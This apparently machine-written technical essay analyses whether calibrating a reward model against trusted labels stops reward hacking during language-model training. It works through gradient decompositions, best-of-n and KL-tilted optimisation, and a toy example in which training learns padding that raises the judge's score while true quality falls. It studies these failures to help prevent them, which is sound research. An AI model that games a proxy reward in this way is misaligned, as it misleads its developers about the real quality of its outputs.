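# Does calibrating a reward model make it safe to optimise? When the remaining noise is harmless and when it can be exploited

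## What it means to calibrate a proxy

A reward model reads an AI system's output and gives it a numerical score for quality. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. Calibrating a reward model means correcting its scores against a smaller set of more trusted judgements, so that answers scored 0.8 are worth 0.8 on average.

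*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes what people want from a model as expensive to measure, noisy and hard to observe. Training also needs many measurements. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on maths problems for only 100 steps, and even that required 25,600 scored answers. So developers use a proxy instead: a model fitted to human preferences, a second language model acting as judge, or an automatic check such as a unit test.

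Reward hacking happens when training raises the proxy but what it stands for stays the same or gets worse. For example, answers may get longer or more flattering without getting better. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that any pattern found in statistics is likely to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*). *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) starts from a familiar pattern in language models, in which true quality rises for a while and then stalls or falls as optimisation moves the model away from where it began.

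### The terms, with numbers

The true reward, V, is how good an output really is, measured by the average label that a trusted but expensive judge would give it. The proxy score, U, is a cheaper substitute for V. The base policy is the model before optimisation (in reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule for choosing outputs). The judge normally labels outputs from the base policy.

Suppose the base policy writes twenty answers. A cheap judge scores them from 1 to 5, giving each score to four answers. An expert then labels every answer from 0 to 10.

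| Proxy score u | Expert's labels V | Average label f(u) | Residuals V − f(u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 1, 2 | 1 | −1, 0, 0, +1 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 4, 5 | 3 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 6, 6 | 5 | −2, 0, +1, +1 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 5, 6 | 4 | −2, −1, +1, +2 |
| 5 | 4, 7, 8, 9 | 7 | −3, 0, +1, +2 |

The third column is the calibrated proxy, the average true reward of base-policy outputs with a given score:

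f(u) = E[V | U = u]

The residual, V − f(U), is the part of V that f(U) misses. It averages zero in every row of the table because f(U) is that row's average V. But these averages are over answers written by the base policy, so the residual may not average zero for answers from another policy.

A perfectly calibrated proxy can still be useless. For example, someone could ignore the cheap judge and give every answer a 4, the mean of all twenty labels. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a constant guess like this can drive the usual measure of calibration error to zero, so they compare judges on measures that also reward telling good answers from bad.

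### Fitting the curve

With five possible scores and plenty of labels, f is a lookup table. *SCRIBE* (2026), a method for training models that use tools, works this way. A judge gives each subgoal a score from 0 to 3, and the method adjusts each score up or down according to how often tasks with that score succeeded. But most reward models return continuous numbers, so two outputs rarely get exactly the same score. The simplest remedy is binning, or dividing the range of scores into intervals and averaging the labels in each. Wide bins hide real differences between outputs, and narrow ones contain too few labels to give reliable averages.

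Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins. It finds the curve that best fits the labels among all curves that never fall as the score rises:

minimise Σᵢ (Vᵢ − f(Uᵢ))², subject to f(u) ≤ f(u′) whenever u ≤ u′

The standard algorithm, pool adjacent violators, goes up the scores and merges neighbours wherever the average outcome drops. In the table the average drops from 5 at score 3 to 4 at score 4, so the algorithm pools those eight answers and assigns both scores the value 4.5. The fitted values become 1, 3, 4.5, 4.5 and 7. Within each flat segment the fitted value equals the average outcome, as *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) explains, and the overall mean stays at 4. Landesberg and Narayan (2025) rely on the mean staying the same in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, where they calibrate a cheap LLM judge to a small set of trusted labels.

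Requiring the curve never to fall makes sense if the dip at score 4 is due to chance in four labels. If the dip is real, the fitted curve hides it, leaving residuals that average +0.5 at score 3 and −0.5 at score 4. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) also found that isotonic regression overfit when a panel of judges produced few distinct scores, and that Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, was the safer default.

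*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used 330 expert-panel evaluations to correct the scores of a jury of three language models, which gave lower scores than the doctors did. The correction, a curve fitted by isotonic regression, raised all the jury's scores and, because the scale stops at 5, moved them closer together.

### Two other things called calibration

A preference model predicts which of two answers people will choose. The usual form, the Bradley–Terry model, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

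P(y beats y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Such a model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often people pick the favoured answer, for example 80% of the time when the stated probability is 80%. Adding 10 to every score changes none of these probabilities, so calibration does not determine the absolute level of the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) therefore treats the scores as a ranking, and describes fitting isotonic regression to observed win rates to convert them to probabilities. Reading the raw scores as probabilities of being right can be badly misleading. Agnihotri and Kapoor put one preference-trained model's scores through the logistic function and got 0.90 where 47% of the answers were correct. Even perfect calibration to win rates would not be calibration to V. If 80% of raters prefer an answer because of its padding, 0.8 is the right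 forecast of their choices, but that answer may still be the worse one.

The other use of the word concerns a language model's stated confidence. A model is calibrated in this sense if it is right about 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2025) use "reward calibration" for work on this problem. They found that reward models favour confident-sounding answers whatever their quality, and they changed the reward so that training would stop producing overconfident models. From here on, calibration means only f(u) = E[V | U = u].

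### How an optimiser uses a score

The probability that a policy produces output y is π(y), the base policy is π₀, and the reward the optimiser receives is r, which here is the calibrated proxy f(U).

**Policy gradient** methods change the model's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest:

∇E[r(Y)] = E[r(Y) · ∇log π(Y)]

The formula follows from ∇π(y) = π(y)·∇log π(y), as long as the reward of a fixed output does not depend on the parameters. In practice, the trainer samples outputs and adjusts the log-probability of each one in proportion to its reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor sample eight answers per problem and weight each by its reward minus the group's average, which makes above-average answers more likely and below-average ones less likely. Replacing r with V gives the direction that would improve true reward, and the gradient error is the difference between that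 direction and the one computed with r.

**Best-of-n** involves no training. It draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest score. Let F(u) be the share of base-policy outputs that score u or less, and F⁻(u) the share that score strictly less. The winner scores u exactly when all n draws are at or below u and at least one reaches it, which gives the formula that Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive:

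P(winner scores u) = F(u)ⁿ − F⁻(u)ⁿ

With the isotonic fit above and n = 2, the winner's calibrated score is 7 with probability 0.36, 4.5 with probability 0.48, 3 with probability 0.12 and 1 with probability 0.04, so the average rises from 4 to 5.08.

**A KL penalty** charges the optimiser for moving away from the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π(Y)/π₀(Y)) over outputs from the new policy, and it is zero only when the two policies agree. The optimiser then maximises

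E[r(Y)] − (1/β) · D(π ‖ π₀)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. (Many papers put β on the penalty itself, so their β is the inverse of this one.) Best-of-n stays fairly close to home on this measure. Beirami and colleagues prove that its divergence is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 even for n = 1,000.

**The exponential tilt** is the policy that solves the penalised problem exactly:

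π_β(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β·r(y)) / Z

Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π_β, the penalised objective is (1/β)·log Z − (1/β)·D(π ‖ π_β). Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π = π_β, so π_β is optimal. With β = 0.5, the probability of an answer worth 7 rises by a factor of exp(3), about 20, relative to that of an answer worth 1. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) proves that the same form solves the problem with a hard limit on divergence. Nobody samples from π_β exactly for a language model, because Z is a sum over every text the model could write. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats it as an ideal for practical methods to approximate.

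### Can calibration be exploited?

The question is whether, after calibration, an optimiser can still raise the expected calibrated proxy without raising the expected true reward. For any policy π, the gap between the two is the average residual on that policy's outputs:

E_π[V] − E_π[f(U)] = E_π[V − f(U)]

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) separates the gap that exists before optimisation from whatever optimisation adds. Calibration sets the first to zero but does not guarantee anything about the second.

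We have decent reasons to expect the second part to be zero as well. Much of Goodhart's law is overshoot, where selecting for a noisy measure also selects for the noise. Manheim and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart. Calibration already corrects for it. If true reward and noise are independent bell curves with mean 0 and equal spread, an output that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and f(4) is 2.

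Calibration can remove a reward hack. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) constructs a generator with three possible outputs. One appears 2% of the time and earns the highest reward for spurious reasons, so strong optimisation concentrates probability on it. Because each output has a different reward, calibration would replace each reward with that output's true quality, provided the labelled sample included the rare output. Aouad and colleagues prove more generally that if the proxy is the expected true reward given everything the policy can act on, then the expected proxy and expected true reward are equal under every policy that acts only on that information.

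The bottom row of the table shows why optimising a calibrated proxy can fail. Four answers scored 5, and the expert gave one of them only a 4. If training produces only answers like that one, the calibrated proxy rises from 4 to 7, but true reward stays at 4, its average under the base policy. The table remains correct for the base policy, but the equality that Aouad and colleagues prove does not apply, because this optimiser acts on differences between answers with the same score.

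Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) prove in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* that, across all stochastic policies, some change of policy improves one reward and worsens another unless one of the two is constant or both rank every policy identically. This leaves little room for a general guarantee that improving a proxy won't worsen the true reward. The theorem doesn't establish whether a given optimiser, starting from a given base policy, would make such a change, and they describe their definition as conservative.

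Experiments have not settled it either. Training with Agnihotri and Kapoor's calibrated judge, which never saw the reference answers, raised their model's accuracy on a standard maths test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key. That is encouraging, but it is one short run by a company testing its own judge. When they trained only on problems the model mostly failed, the judge was no longer calibrated on the answers it scored. Its average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were correct. They attribute the mismatch to the harder problems and saw no sign that the model was learning to exploit it.

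Which way a particular proxy goes depends on things that someone can check before and during optimisation:

1. What the gradient of the calibrated proxy contains, and how large the gradient error is.
2. Whether the optimiser changes an output's probability only according to its score, or can also favour some outputs over others with the same score.
3. What f conditions on: the score alone, or the prompt and features such as length as well.
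4. What kind of noise remains in the residual, and in particular whether it is heavy-tailed, with extreme values that become rare more slowly than exponentially.
5. Whether the labelled outputs include the sort that the optimised policy will write.
6. Whether fresh labels on the optimised policy's outputs still average out to f, and what to do if they don't.

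## Split the gradient into what calibration fixes and what it leaves

Write s for ∇log π(Y), the quantity that policy-gradient training multiplies by the reward. It has one entry for each parameter of the model, and the entry is the rate at which the output's log-probability rises as that parameter rises. Over the policy's own outputs every entry of s averages zero, because probabilities sum to one and whatever some outputs gain, others lose:

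E[s] = Σ π(y)·∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇1 = 0

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026), a paper on how sharing parameters across prompts affects reward hacking, uses this fact to write the policy gradient as the covariance of r and s. Training therefore responds only to differences in reward, so adding 10 to every score leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

### The derivation

The true reward of any output is its calibrated proxy plus its residual, V = f(U) + (V − f(U)). Multiply both sides by s and average over the policy's outputs:

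E[V s] = E[f(U) s] + E[(V − f(U)) s]

The left-hand side is the true gradient. An optimiser of the calibrated proxy follows only the first term on the right, so the gradient error is

E[f(U) s] − E[V s] = −E[(V − f(U)) s]

So far this is true of any function f. Calibration adds the fact that, under the base policy, the residual averages zero among the outputs with any given score. When one of two quantities averages zero, the average of their product is their covariance, so at the base policy the missing term is

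E[(V − f(U)) s] = E[Cov(V − f(U), s | U)]

The right-hand side is the covariance among outputs that share a score, averaged over the scores. In the earlier table, four answers scored 5. A parameter that favours the one worth 4 over the other three has a negative covariance at that score, which the calibrated proxy doesn't reflect because it is 7 for all four.

A trainer who uses the raw score U as the reward has a second error on top of this one:

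E[U s] − E[V s] = E[(U − f(U)) s] − E[(V − f(U)) s]

Calibration removes the first term on the right, which comes from scores that are too high or too low on average. It leaves the second term unchanged.

The missing term also has a more intuitive reading. The average true reward at score u is E[V | U = u], and as the policy changes, the mix of outputs earning that score changes too. Differentiating the average with the quotient rule gives

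∇E[V | U = u] = E[V s | U = u] − f(u)·E[s | U = u] = Cov(V, s | U = u)

So the missing term is the average rate at which the calibration curve changes, which training against a fixed curve treats as zero.

### Quality and padding

Suppose every answer has a quality q and an amount of padding l, and that under the base policy these are independent standard normals (bell curves with mean 0 and standard deviation 1). Padding makes an answer worse, but it raises the judge's score:

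V = q − 0.5l, U = q + l

For normal variables, the average of V at a given U is linear in U, with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U) = (1 − 0.5)/2 = 0.25, so f(u) = 0.25u. The residual V − f(U) is q − 0.5l − 0.25(q + l) = 0.75(q − l). It is independent of U, so it has the same mean of zero and the same spread at every score, and f would pass any calibration test on base-policy outputs. But quality and padding fully determine the residual, so of two answers with equal quality, the more padded one always has the lower residual.

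Training moves the mean quality and the mean padding, with one parameter for each, and leaves the spreads fixed. At the base policy, s = (q, l), so the true gradient E[V s] is (1, −0.5), which points towards more quality and less padding. The gradient of the raw score is (1, 1), and that of the calibrated proxy is (0.25, 0.25). Calibration cuts the gradient to a quarter of its length but does not change its direction.

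This needn't do any harm. Following (0.25, 0.25) moves both means equally, and a shift of (1, 1) raises the average of f by 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 and the average of V by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. The calibrated proxy predicts the gain correctly because the gradient error, (−0.75, 0.75), is at right angles to the shift. The error does make the policy miss an improvement, since it could have cut its padding. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that, under the exponential tilt, this kind of loss equals the covariance, under the base policy, between the true reward and the difference in the weights that the two tilts assign. With β = 1, tilting by V moves the means to (1, −0.5) and gains 1.25 in true reward. Tilting by f moves them to (0.25, 0.25) and gains 0.125, as f predicts.

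Problems arise when padding is easier to learn than quality. Suppose a unit change in the padding parameter moves mean padding by 2, while a unit change in the quality parameter still moves mean quality by 1. Then s = (q, 2l).

| Quantity | Gradient, both equally easy to learn | Gradient, padding twice as responsive |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score U | (1, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Calibrated proxy f(U) | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.5) |
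| True reward V | (1, −0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Missing term, from V − f(U) | (0.75, −0.75) | (0.75, −1.5) |

A step of size 4 along the calibrated gradient in the last column changes the parameters by (1, 2) and the means by (1, 4). Mean padding rises four times as much as mean quality because the factor of 2 scales both the gradient and the parameter's effect on the mean. The average of f rises by 0.25 × 5 = 1.25, while the average of V changes by 1 − 0.5 × 4 = −1. If padding is k times as responsive as quality, mean quality and mean padding move in the ratio 1 to k², and true reward falls whenever k is above √2, or about 1.41.

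The judge, the labels and the curve are the same in both columns. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of models, linear softmax policies, where each output has a vector of features and its log-probability is linear in them apart from a normalising constant. (The padding example has this form, with features q and 2l in the last column.) They show that each output influences the others in proportion to the product of its probability, its advantage (reward minus the policy's average reward) and the overlap between the two outputs' features. Doubling the padding feature quadruples the contribution of shared padding to that overlap. A hack shared by many likely outputs is therefore much more dangerous than an equally large scoring error on one odd answer.

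Some reward errors barely affect training, and a few even help. Shang and colleagues prove that wrong rewards on outputs the initial policy almost never produces barely change the result of training over a fixed period. They also prove that training on the true reward can stall for a long time around likely but mediocre outputs, so scoring those outputs too low can speed up progress. These proofs assume a single prompt and exact gradients. They also built measures that weight a reward model's ranking errors by expected harm. These usually predicted the results of language-model training better than plain ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A gradient error harms training only if it lines up with the direction in which the policy moves, so a nonzero error does not by itself show that training will go wrong.

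### When the missing term is zero

If s depends on the output only through its score, then s is constant among outputs with the same score, so its covariance with the residual is zero. A policy with a single parameter that raises quality and padding together meets this condition, since s = q + l = U. Best-of-n does too, because the score alone determines which output it keeps.

The missing term is also zero under mean sufficiency, the assumption that once the score is known, nothing else about the output helps to predict its true reward. Every residual V − f(U) is then zero, whatever the policy, though individual labels can still differ from V because V is an average. Landesberg and Narayan give mean sufficiency as one condition under which a calibration stays correct on average under a new policy. Mean sufficiency fails in the padding example. An answer with q = 1 and l = 0 and an answer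 with q = 0 and l = 1 both score 1, so the calibrated proxy gives both 0.25, but the first is worth 1 and the second −0.5.

Even if neither condition holds, the residual may happen to be uncorrelated with every entry of s. It can then be large and predictable, as long as it is predictable only from things that training can't move in a first step. We can ensure this by fitting the approximate reward by least squares with the entries of s as inputs, a method that goes back to Sutton, McAllester and colleagues, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. Least squares always leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with its inputs, so the missing term is zero. *Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2022) gives a short proof, in which the fit makes the average of residual times s zero, and subtracting that zero from the true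 gradient turns it into the approximate one. *Approximation Benefits of Policy Gradient Methods with Aggregated States* (2020) explains geometrically that the fit projects the true values onto the directions in which the policy can move, so the error is at right angles to all of them.

A reward fitted this way need not be calibrated. We can change the example by adding an extra penalty for padding far from the average in either direction, so that V = q − 0.5l − 0.5(l² − 1). Least squares on q and l returns q − 0.5l, whose gradient is exactly right at the base policy. But answers it scores at 3 are worth only 2.38 on average. The gradient also stops matching once the policy moves. When mean padding reaches 1, the true gradient in padding is −1.5, but the old fit still gives −0.5.

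Calibration alone makes none of the three conditions true, but it does make the residual uncorrelated with any function of the score. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) states this property in general form and uses it to test reward models that score half-finished answers. Those models' residuals correlated positively with the current score, so the partial scores weren't true conditional averages. This is a good test of calibration, but passing it doesn't determine the residual's covariance with s, because s depends on the whole output.

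In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model that judges the work of coding agents without running any tests. They argue that calibration matters for reinforcement learning because a calibrated reward produces "no systematic bias in the expected gradient". They go directly from E[c | r] = r, where r is the score and c is 1 for a correct solution and 0 otherwise, to E[r s] = E[c s]. But c can be replaced by its average at each score inside a product with s only if c and s are uncorrelated among outputs with that score. Their formula for the bias therefore includes only the part that calibration removes.

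Shum and colleagues' experiments still make it likely that a badly calibrated reward is worse to train on. Two of their reward models gave nearly the same improvement when used to pick the best of several attempts (4.7% and 4.5%). But when used as training rewards, one produced steady progress, while training with the other collapsed. The successful one had about a third of the other's calibration error. It was also better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and its training data had more successes and came from more models and sources, so we can't tell how much of the difference was due to calibration. Another reward model, which they chose for its poor calibration, left the trained agent at 15.0 on a test of terminal tasks, against 31.3 with SWE-RM, but it had learned from only 5,000 examples, while SWE-RM had about 100,000. These results are compatible with the first error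 term being large in practice, but they don't measure the second.

### A correct level is not a correct direction

An obvious repair is to collect new labels and refit f after every step. In the padding example it fixes the wrong thing.

When the mean quality is a and the mean padding is b, the refitted curve is

f(u) = 0.25u + 0.75(a − b)

After the shift of (1, 4), the refitted curve is 0.25u − 2.25. The average score is now 5, so the curve gives an average of 1.25 − 2.25 = −1, which is the correct true reward. The old curve would have given 1.25. But refitting has changed only the constant, which doesn't affect the gradient because s averages zero. The next step therefore goes in the same direction as the last, to (2, 8), where true reward is −2. Refitting again correctly gives −2, and training continues.

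The same thing happens with any policy and any judge. Write f_θ for the curve refitted at parameters θ. Its average equals the true average at every θ, so the two have the same derivative:

∇E[V] = E[f_θ(U) s] + E[∇f_θ(U)]

The policy-gradient update treats the reward of a fixed output as a constant, so it computes only the first term. It omits the second term, the movement of the curve, which is again the missing covariance. The update doesn't use the refitted averages, but a person who plots them will see them go 0, −1, −2 and can stop the run.

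*Surrogate Metric Evaluation is a Causal Inference Problem*, a conference talk abstract, similarly argues that any proxy's correlation with its target matters less than whether improvements in one match improvements in the other, and that optimisation stops being useful when they no longer match. Landesberg and Narayan make a related distinction between reporting a policy's absolute value and ranking one policy above another. Reporting the value requires an average residual of zero. A ranking stays correct if the bias is the same for both policies, but is wrong if the bias differs enough to reverse their order. Choosing a training direction means ranking nearby policies. In the example, the average residual is 0.75(a − b), which is 0 at the base policy and still 0 after the shift of (1, 1), but −2.25 after the shift of (1, 4).

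A small step along the calibrated gradient raises true reward only if that gradient and the true one are less than 90° apart. The angle is about 72° in the first column of the table and 108° in the second. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses a related angle to measure how far a proxy is from the true reward, after removing whatever can't affect the comparison between policies. That angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies the same way. In experiments on grid worlds and other small artificial environments, with randomly drawn rewards, true reward rose and then fell under increasing optimisation in 19.3% of cases. None of those proxies had been calibrated, and the percentage shouldn't be applied to language models. The outcome's dependence on the angle between the rewards does carry over, but a table of average labels by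 score doesn't contain that angle.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) proves that no metric computed on a fixed audit set can distinguish a reward model correction that worked from one that overshot or pushed the policy towards another bias. This holds even if the auditor knows the true reward of everything in the set. The padding example illustrates this, because its two columns have the same answers, scores and labels and differ only in how the policy responds to training.

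They also produced the effect in a real model, a Llama with 3 billion parameters, by training it for 600 steps with a length penalty subtracted from its reward. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became more confident in them and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test stayed the same. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty seems responsible. This was one small model with four random seeds, and a length penalty is a different operation from calibration. Still, the decomposition predicts this kind of failure when someone corrects a reward on one set of outputs and then trains on others.

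The missing term is an average, so we can estimate it by labelling a sample of the current policy's outputs, multiplying each residual by that output's s, and taking the mean. We then add this estimate to the gradient computed from f. The labels should be separate from those used to fit f. *A Multi-Fidelity Control Variate Approach for Policy Gradient Estimation* (2025) uses a closely related method to combine plentiful low-fidelity samples with scarce high-fidelity ones. It proves that the combined estimate is unbiased and, with the best weighting, has lower variance than an estimate from the high-fidelity samples alone whenever the two kinds are correlated.

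How many labels this saves depends on how good the proxy is. In the example with equal learning speeds, its score explains a tenth of the variance in true reward. Even with unlimited scores, the correction reduces the total variance of the labelled gradient estimate only from 3.75 to 3.375, so reaching a given precision takes about 10% fewer expert labels than training on expert labels from the start.

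### What an increasing curve changes

Isotonic regression and Platt scaling normally produce curves that rise with the score. If the calibration curve f is strictly increasing, then U(y) > U(y′) implies f(U(y)) > f(U(y′)), so calibration doesn't change which output ranks first. For example, best-of-n picks the same answer whether it uses the raw score u or the calibrated score 0.25u, even if that answer is padded.

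Calibration changes the strength of the incentive, and how much that matters depends on the training method. Plain policy gradient on 0.25u takes steps a quarter as long as it would on u. With a KL penalty, as Lamparth and colleagues note, multiplying the reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by it. Calibration in the example therefore makes the penalty four times as strong relative to the reward. That keeps the policy closer to its starting point, but a developer could do the same without labels by increasing the penalty. With GRPO, a widely used method that compares several answers to the same prompt, calibrating the judge in the example would not change the update. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that GRPO differs from other policy-gradient methods in dividing each answer's advantage by the standard deviation. Multiplying every reward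 by 0.25 multiplies the standard deviation by 0.25 as well, and the two cancel.

A calibration curve that isn't straight changes the relative spacing between scores. In the isotonic fit from the earlier table, scores of 1, 3 and 5 become 1, 4.5 and 7. Suppose one policy always scores 3, and another scores 5 on 55% of its answers and 1 on the rest. The second has the higher raw average, 3.2 against 3, but the lower calibrated average, 4.3 against 4.5. So an increasing curve can change which policy has the higher average even though it keeps individual outputs in the same order, and an optimiser choosing between steady and erratic behaviour may choose differently after calibration. This can be an improvement, since the calibrated averages are the right ones for the labelled outputs.

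The incentive to raise the score disappears only where the curve is flat. In the isotonic fit, for example, raising an answer's score from 3 to 4 gains nothing. If a judge gave its highest scores mostly to padded answers that experts rated no better than the rest, the fitted curve would level off near the top. Beyond that point, training would reward neither adding padding nor removing it.

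## Check whether the optimiser acts only through the score

The strongest argument for calibrating a reward model applies to optimisers that change an output's probability only according to its score. For these optimisers, the gradient error is zero, so the first step is correct. The calibrated proxy also keeps predicting the true reward exactly, however strongly it is optimised.

### Why the curve stays correct

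Take a single prompt. A score-only optimiser multiplies each output's base probability by a weight that depends on nothing but its score:

π(y) = π₀(y) · w(U(y))

Outputs with the same score u have the same weight, so the weight cancels when we work out how the new policy divides its probability among them:

π(y | U = u) = π₀(y)·w(u) / Σ π₀(y′)·w(u) = π₀(y | U = u)

The sum runs over all outputs y′ that score u. The new policy may reach high scores far more often, but at any given score it produces the same mix of outputs as the base policy. V therefore has the same distribution at each score as before, its average there is still f(u), and

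E_π[V] = E_π[f(U)]

This holds even if the residual is large. Two answers with the same score can differ widely in quality, as long as the optimiser has no way to favour one over the other.

If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it is score-only, with weight (F(u)ⁿ − F⁻(u)ⁿ) / (F(u) − F⁻(u)). The exponential tilt of f is also score-only, with weight exp(β·f(u))/Z. Khalaf and colleagues study two variants of best-of-n that are score-only too. Soft best-of-n picks one of the n outputs at random, with probability proportional to the exponential of a constant times its score. Best-of-Poisson draws n itself at random and then runs best-of-n. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) point out in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* that best-of-n doesn't always come close to the tilt, but the argument here applies to both because it covers any weight that depends only on the score.

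The direction of the change follows in another line. The weights average 1 under the base policy, so, writing a subscript 0 for averages under that policy,

E_π[V] − E₀[V] = E₀[w(U)·f(U)] − E₀[w(U)]·E₀[f(U)] = Cov₀(w(U), f(U))

If w never falls as f rises, this covariance can't be negative. When we draw two outputs independently from the base policy, the one with the higher f has at least as high a weight. The difference in f times the difference in weight is therefore never negative, and the average of this product is twice the covariance. Tilting by f meets the condition because exp(β·f) rises with f, so for a fixed prompt and an exactly known f, it can't lower the expected true reward at any β. The same is true of best-of-n if it ranks outputs by f.

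Skalse and colleagues call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward, and they prove that almost no proxy is unhackable over all stochastic policies. Score-only policies are a small subset of these, and f is unhackable on that subset because its expected value equals the expected true reward.

### Optimise f, not the raw score

The guarantee applies to an optimiser that prefers outputs with higher f. If the optimiser instead tilts the policy by the raw score, the true reward changes with β at the rate Cov(f(U), U), taken under the tilted policy, which turns negative if the policy reaches a range where f falls as the score rises. Khalaf and colleagues use the same covariance to find where soft best-of-n should stop. In one experiment, they used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that equalled the true reward except among the top scorers,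 where the true reward fell as the score rose. Best-of-n on that proxy first improved the true reward and then made it worse. An exact calibration curve would also fall at the top, so an optimiser ranking by f would place those answers lower than the raw score does.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives an example with five possible outputs, whose average true reward is 0.31. The proxy gives its highest scores to two rare outputs with low true reward. As the tilt by the proxy gets stronger, the average true reward rises to about 0.67, then falls to 0.40 at β = 20. Each output has a different score, so f equals the true reward in this example. Tilting by f instead, also with β = 20, raises the average to 0.90, the true reward of the best output.

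Isotonic regression can't fit a curve that falls, but a weaker version of the guarantee still holds. In the earlier table of twenty answers, the outputs that the regression assigned 4.5 are worth 4.5 on average. An optimiser that uses only the fitted values is score-only with respect to them. If we treat those twenty answers as the whole population and the developer breaks ties at random, the true average under best-of-2 matches the predicted 5.08. Breaking ties by the raw score instead, as happens when the code ranks by U and applies the curve afterwards, lowers the true average to 5.04. Ranking by the exact averages, including the dip, gives 5.12.

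### Best of sixteen

As in the earlier bell-curve example, suppose U is the sum of true reward and independent noise, both standard normal, so f(u) = u/2. Suppose also that we draw 16 answers and keep the one with the highest score.

The largest of 16 independent standard normal values averages 1.77. U has standard deviation √2, so the winner's raw score averages 1.77 × √2 = 2.50. Its true reward averages 1.25, as the calibrated proxy predicts (2.50/2), and noise makes up the other 1.25. With 1,000 answers, the raw score averages 4.58 and the true reward 2.29. As the number of answers grows, the raw score overstates the true reward by more, but the calibrated prediction stays correct and the selected answer's true reward keeps rising on average.

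Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, shows that in this normal model, best-of-n captures a share of the possible gain equal to the correlation between score and true reward, whatever n is. The correlation here is 1/√2, or 0.71, so best-of-n gains 1.25, which is 71% of the 1.77 that a perfect judge would achieve.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, studied the same exaggeration in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is right on average, the highest one tends to be too high, because overestimating an option makes it more likely to come top. In one of their examples, three options are each worth zero, and the estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is then 0.85 too high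 on average. This overestimate shrinks as the true values of the options move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced the original figures for this effect after finding an error in their simulation, but the corrected figures show the same pattern.

Their Bayesian correction starts with a prior, the distribution of values that options of this kind usually have, and replaces each estimate with the average true value given that estimate. In the example, the right prior puts every option at zero, so the corrected estimates are all zero and no disappointment remains. The formula f(u) = E[V | U = u] is the same correction, with the base policy's outputs as the prior. A developer with labels doesn't have to guess the prior, because the labelled outputs already contain it. Analysts without such labels can use hierarchical models, which estimate the prior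 from the options themselves. According to *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Smith and Winkler's paper and another published a year later both took this approach.

The correction is only as good as the prior. If the base policy's answers have mean m and variance τ², and the noise still has variance 1, the right curve is

f(u) = m + (u − m)·τ²/(τ² + 1)

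Suppose a developer fits u/2 on one kind of prompt and uses it on others:

| Answers to the new prompt | Predicted before selection | True before selection | Predicted, best of 16 | True, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the fit (m = 0, τ = 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Worse on average (m = −1, τ = 1) | −0.50 | −1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| More alike in quality (m = 0, τ = 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

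When the answers are worse on average, the prediction is too high by 0.5 both before and after selection, so the predicted gain of 1.25 is right. When the answers are more alike in quality, the average prediction is right before selection, so checking only the average on ordinary outputs would not reveal a problem. But the judge's noise accounts for most of the differences between scores, so the true gain is well under half of what the curve predicts.

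### One curve for many prompts

Developers rarely have enough labels to fit a curve for each prompt, so they pool labels from many prompts and fit one curve. Pooling can break the guarantee even if the fit is perfect.

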